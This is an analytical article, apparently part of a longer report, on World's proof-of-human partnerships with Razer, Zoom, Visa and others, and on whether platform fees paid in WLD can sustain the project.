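World's partnership with Razer, a gaming hardware company, began about a month before the San Francisco launch. The Defiant's *World App Expands Ecosystem into Gaming With Razer Partnership* reported the plan to link World ID to Razer ID, the account players use for Razer's services. World promoted the partnership with a survey in which 59% of gamers said they regularly met bots and 18% said they had quit games because of them. World commissioned the survey, so the figures deserve some caution.

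Razer has since introduced the link. A player signs in to Razer ID, chooses "Verify with World ID" on the account page and follows the instructions in World App. The account then gets a human badge. According to Razer's *YOUR SSO Proof of Human FOR THE AI GAMING ERA*, game developers can build on the same sign-in system to keep out bots or deal with bullying.

The badge does little inside a game until that game's developer uses it. Tokyo Beast, a blockchain game, was the first to use it. The reviewer in PC Gamer's *Razer is collaborating on a gaming captcha to combat AI powered bots* plainly disliked the game and could not imagine game companies signing up "en masse" to a blockchain-based check. No major game seems to require a verified Razer ID so far, which supports that view.

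Verification at sign-in would help against someone who runs hundreds of bot accounts to collect in-game currency, and against banned players who return under new names, but it wouldn't stop a verified player from using aiming software. Razer asks in its advertising whether players can be certain that their opponent is human, but a badge on the opponent's account can't give them that certainty.

Some badge holders may not have been to an Orb. World ID has three levels, which Axios lists as a selfie, a government document and an Orb scan, and each company chooses the level it requires. Tinder specifies an Orb for its badge. Razer says World ID uses both Orbs and document checks, but doesn't specify which its badge needs. The company also disclaims responsibility for the result, telling users that it "does not design, audit, or control" World's methods.

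The Orbs that World promised for Razer's shops arrived, at least in what Razer calls "select RazerStores". Razer also offered verified users $10 off a $99 purchase, with 10,000 codes available, and later extended the offer.

The other plans seem to have stalled. World and Razer had announced tournaments called "League of Humans", but there seem to be no reports that any took place. Blania also told TBPN that Razer was building World's verification into its webcams, which would check live video against the Orb's signed photograph to rule out a deepfake. Razer does not seem to have released such a webcam, and its page about World ID mentions neither project.

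### Zoom, Docusign and the social networks

The webcam idea reached customers through Zoom, which needs no special camera for it. World announced the Zoom integration in April 2026, and Torpey reports that business customers could use it from 18 October. Nusca's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) reports that participants who pass World's face comparison get a blue badge on screen, and that companies can reserve the check for sensitive calls. The check analyses only the video, so it can't detect a cloned voice. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) describes how Blania presented it the next day at a finance conference in Las Vegas, as part of a package for banks that also includes AgentKit. The first testers included Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, but Pantera and Bain's crypto arm had both bought WLD, so their interest is weak evidence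 of demand from companies with no stake in World. Docusign was testing World ID in April 2026 as a way to confirm that a human is behind an electronic signature, but no general release seems to have followed.

World also wanted social networks to adopt World ID, since Blania expected bots to do some of their worst damage there. In May 2025 he said that the heads of large consumer platforms had been contacting the company, and that it had enough demand but lacked the capacity to deploy. No major social network seems to have adopted World ID by December 2026, though one may be testing it privately. Meta built its own alternative. *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* (Smith, 2026) reports that the badge, introduced in July 2026, uses selfies to counter scammers who use generative AI. *Facebook is getting a free verified badge to help spot real people* (Agarwal,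 2026) adds that it is free for users. Like Tinder's Face Check, the badge works for people who live far from an Orb.

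## Visa, payments and who pays for verification

Visa's partnership with World would let people spend the balance in their World App wallets at ordinary shops. Unlike Tinder and Razer, Visa did not agree to check its own users with World ID, so the partnership would not keep bots off its network. The payments plan dates back to at least March 2025, when Biometric Update's *World Wallet courting connection with Visa for stablecoin payments* relayed a CoinDesk report on the talks. An unnamed source described a wallet with which people could "load to wallet, send to wallet, spend from card".

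### The World Card

The product was the World Card, a Visa debit card linked to the wallet. A $16 lunch would go roughly like this.

1. The customer taps the card, and the shop's terminal sends an ordinary Visa request for $16.
2. The company running the card checks that the customer's wallet holds enough WLD or another digital asset.
3. It converts enough of that balance to cover the bill. At the launch-night price this would have been about 15 WLD, nearly the whole grant for an Orb scan.
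4. The shop receives dollars.

Thailand4's *World Unveils Game-Changing Tools* (2025) describes the start and end of a World Card payment, from the user's wallet to the merchant's dollars. The steps in between are inferred from how such cards usually work. In Visa's programme for stablecoin cards, a company called Bridge converts the funds and Lead Bank is the financial institution behind the cards. World does not seem to have said who would fill these roles for the World Card.

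Heath reported that a customer needed a World ID to get the card. This was the proof-of-human check, and neither Visa nor the shop would learn anything about who was making a particular purchase. A thief could therefore use a stolen World Card, as could an AI agent with the card number. An American bank would normally also have to check a cardholder's legal identity, so the card could hardly be as anonymous as a World ID is on a dating app.

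World also promised that customers who paid for AI subscriptions with the card would get some WLD back. Card rewards usually come out of interchange, a small fee that the merchant's bank pays the card's issuer on each purchase. The card could therefore have earned money from shops for handling payments, but nobody would have been paying for verification.

World planned to release the card in the United States later in 2025, although its own text called the card "proposed". In December 2025, Tools for Humanity's *The New World App* moved the date to the first quarter of 2026 and added that the card would work with Apple Pay. By October 2026, the App Store's *World Money* listing, which covers the renamed World App, described dollar accounts, transfers, investing and interest, but no card. No launch seems to have been reported by early December. The wallet's users can, however, spend from it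 in shops in Argentina, where over a million points of sale accept its QR-code payments.

### Stripe, Circle, Kalshi and Morpho

World's other financial partners have delivered more, though most of what they added has little to do with proof of human.

Circle issues USDC, a stablecoin worth one dollar. World App had been using "bridged" USDC, meaning that a go-between locked up the real coins on another blockchain and issued substitutes on World Chain, the project's own blockchain. The substitutes could lose their backing if someone stole the locked coins. In June 2025, Circle began issuing USDC directly on World Chain, which removed that risk.

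Stripe helps users move ordinary money into the app. Its subsidiary Bridge, the company from Visa's stablecoin programme, provides US dollar accounts in 18 countries, and users can have their wages paid into them. According to The Block's *World launches 'World Money' super app with stablecoins, Stripe integration* (2026), Stripe also lets Americans convert money from Apple Pay into stablecoins, typically within minutes. Kalshi, which runs prediction markets where people bet on future events, joined World App as a mini app at the time of the launch, and by December 2025 users could open it inside a chat. None of these three services appears to require an Orb scan.

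Morpho is a partial exception. It makes software for lending and borrowing crypto without a bank, and World uses it to pay interest of up to 15% a year on a user's first $1,000 in USDC and up to 18% on the first 1,000 WLD. Without a uniqueness check, someone with $100,000 in USDC could get around the cap by spreading it over 100 accounts, and collect up to $15,000 a year instead of $150. Tools for Humanity cites World ID's limit of one account per human as the safeguard, and The Block reports that a World ID unlocks boosted rates.

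Protecting a promotion with World ID is a good use of proof of human, and probably the clearest one in the payments business. But the promotion is World's own, so World ID keeps the project from overpaying its users without bringing in a fee from an outside company.

World renamed the app World Money in September 2026, a few weeks before giving World ID a separate app. It still presents the two as one idea, arguing that as fake accounts get cheaper, "a network of humans becomes the thing money rails can't fake". But people can apparently use World Money to hold dollars, send them abroad and buy gold without verifying at an Orb.

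### The plan for fees

World's plan is for platforms to pay for verification. World gives WLD to early users to build up a large verified population. Once enough people have a World ID, it becomes useful to platforms with a bot problem, which then pay fees in WLD to use it.

Blania defends the token as a way to attract people while a World ID still has few uses, and he expects platforms such as dating apps to pay once the network is large enough. Adrian Ludwig said the launch was not about a small crypto payment. That fairly describes what the company wants, but Blania himself estimates that more than half of the people enrolling came for the incentive.

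Platforms might, in principle, pay for verification. Companies already pay for text-message codes and document checks, and fake accounts cost them money in moderation, refunds and lost users. World's fee would have to be lower than that cost and lower than the price of a good-enough alternative. The second condition is harder for World to meet, since Tinder built Face Check for itself. Neither Match Group nor Razer seems to have said that it pays World, and both offered their users rewards for connecting a World ID.

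It is less clear why platforms should pay the fees in WLD. A dating company has no obvious reason to want a volatile token, though an intermediary could buy it on the company's behalf. World has a reason to want fees in WLD, because if platforms have to buy the token, their demand supports its price and makes the tokens World gave to users, staff and investors worth more. The hope of such gains also made WLD awkward under US securities law.

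The link from fees to price is weaker than it sounds, because a token that someone buys, spends and sells again supports the price only while somebody is holding it. The value of the WLD tied up in this way is roughly

annual fees × average holding time in years.

If platforms paid a total of 10 cents a month for each of the 18 million verified people, fees would come to about $22 million a year. That price is invented, and the adoption is far beyond World's current level. If recipients sold the tokens a week after platforms bought them, the fees would keep only about $415,000 worth of WLD off the market at any time. The fees would matter much to WLD's holders only if recipients kept the tokens for years or destroyed them.

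### What has come in since

The first fee revenue was supposed to arrive in late 2025. Tools for Humanity's announcement that December covers chat, stablecoins, interest and the delayed card, but names no platform that pays for verification. World does not seem to have published a figure for fee income since then. It may have some, particularly from the Zoom product, but outsiders can't tell whether fees cover even the cost of running the Orbs.

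World is also behind on the second step of the plan, building a population large enough to attract platforms. In December 2025 Tools for Humanity counted "almost 20 million" verified World IDs and said somebody verified at an Orb every 3.6 seconds, or about 730,000 people a month. At that pace World would have added some 7 million by October 2026, but its App Store listing that month still gave "more than 18 million verified humans", the same round number World had used in April. The listing may be out of date, and the December count may include people who verified with a passport. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with growth at the December rate.

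WLD's price has not recovered either. It ended launch night at about $1.05, according to Blockworks, which was already about 91% below its March 2024 peak of a little under $12. Torpey's figure for October 2026, about 95% below the peak, implies a price of around $0.60. The 16 WLD that an American could take on the first night was worth about $17 then and less than $10 by October 2026.

Part of the fall in WLD's price reflects the wider market, since Bitcoin also fell, though only by about an eighth over the same period. World also keeps handing out new WLD, and many recipients presumably sell it. The price is therefore a poor measure of whether platforms want proof of human. It still matters to World's plan, because the grants bring people to the Orb, and the same 16 WLD is now worth much less. World can give each person more tokens to compensate, but that puts still more WLD on the market.

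### The July 2026 token sale

Investors have put money into the project, which platforms have not visibly done. In July 2026 its foundation raised $52.5 million by selling WLD. The money is meant to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents (PYMNTS, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, 2026). The crypto investment firm Pantera Capital led the sale. The other buyers were Bain Capital Crypto, Eightco Holdings, Selini Capital and Susquehanna Crypto (Dina, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, 2026). The buyers cannot sell the tokens for 12 months.

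The lock-up makes this better evidence than an ordinary purchase of WLD, since the buyers could not be planning to resell within days and evidently think the token has a future. Eightco's reasons are a little different, because the listed company had already made WLD its main treasury asset and benefits from anything that keeps the project going. More importantly, the sale is funding, not revenue. It pays for World to keep looking for customers, and at the hypothetical price above it is worth more than two years of fees from every verified person.

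### World ID for banks

The most serious attempt to find those customers is the package for banks and other financial firms that Blania presented in October 2026. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, calls it World's first product for a specific industry. The package combines the World ID app, the Zoom check and AgentKit, all of which already existed.

Accounts differ on who is using the product. Abrams reports that World named four "design partners": the private equity firm Bain Capital, the fund manager VanEck, the video-meeting company OpenExchange and the security start-up Outtake. World did not name any bank that uses the product. Nusca's newsletter described the same news as big financial firms "adopting" the technology, with Orbs in their offices to enrol employees. Abrams's description is safer, because a design partner usually helps to shape a product and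 tries it out, perhaps for free.

Even so, finance looks like a more promising market for World than dating. One deepfaked video call can cost a firm millions of dollars, so a firm could sensibly pay far more than 10 cents a month for each employee. A bank that wants to protect its internal calls also needs only its own staff to visit an Orb, so it doesn't have to wait for World to enrol half the country.

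Success here would fit poorly with the original plan, however. Employees who enrol because their employer asks them to don't need a grant of WLD as an incentive. Their employer already knows who they are, so it has less use for a system that can tell one anonymous person from a billion others, and other vendors can also compare a face on a call with a trusted photograph. Banks would presumably rather pay in dollars. World does not seem to have published a price for the suite or said whether any of the money would go through WLD. If none does, Tools for Humanity could build a decent business selling security to companies while the people who accepted the token in exchange for a scan get nothing from it.
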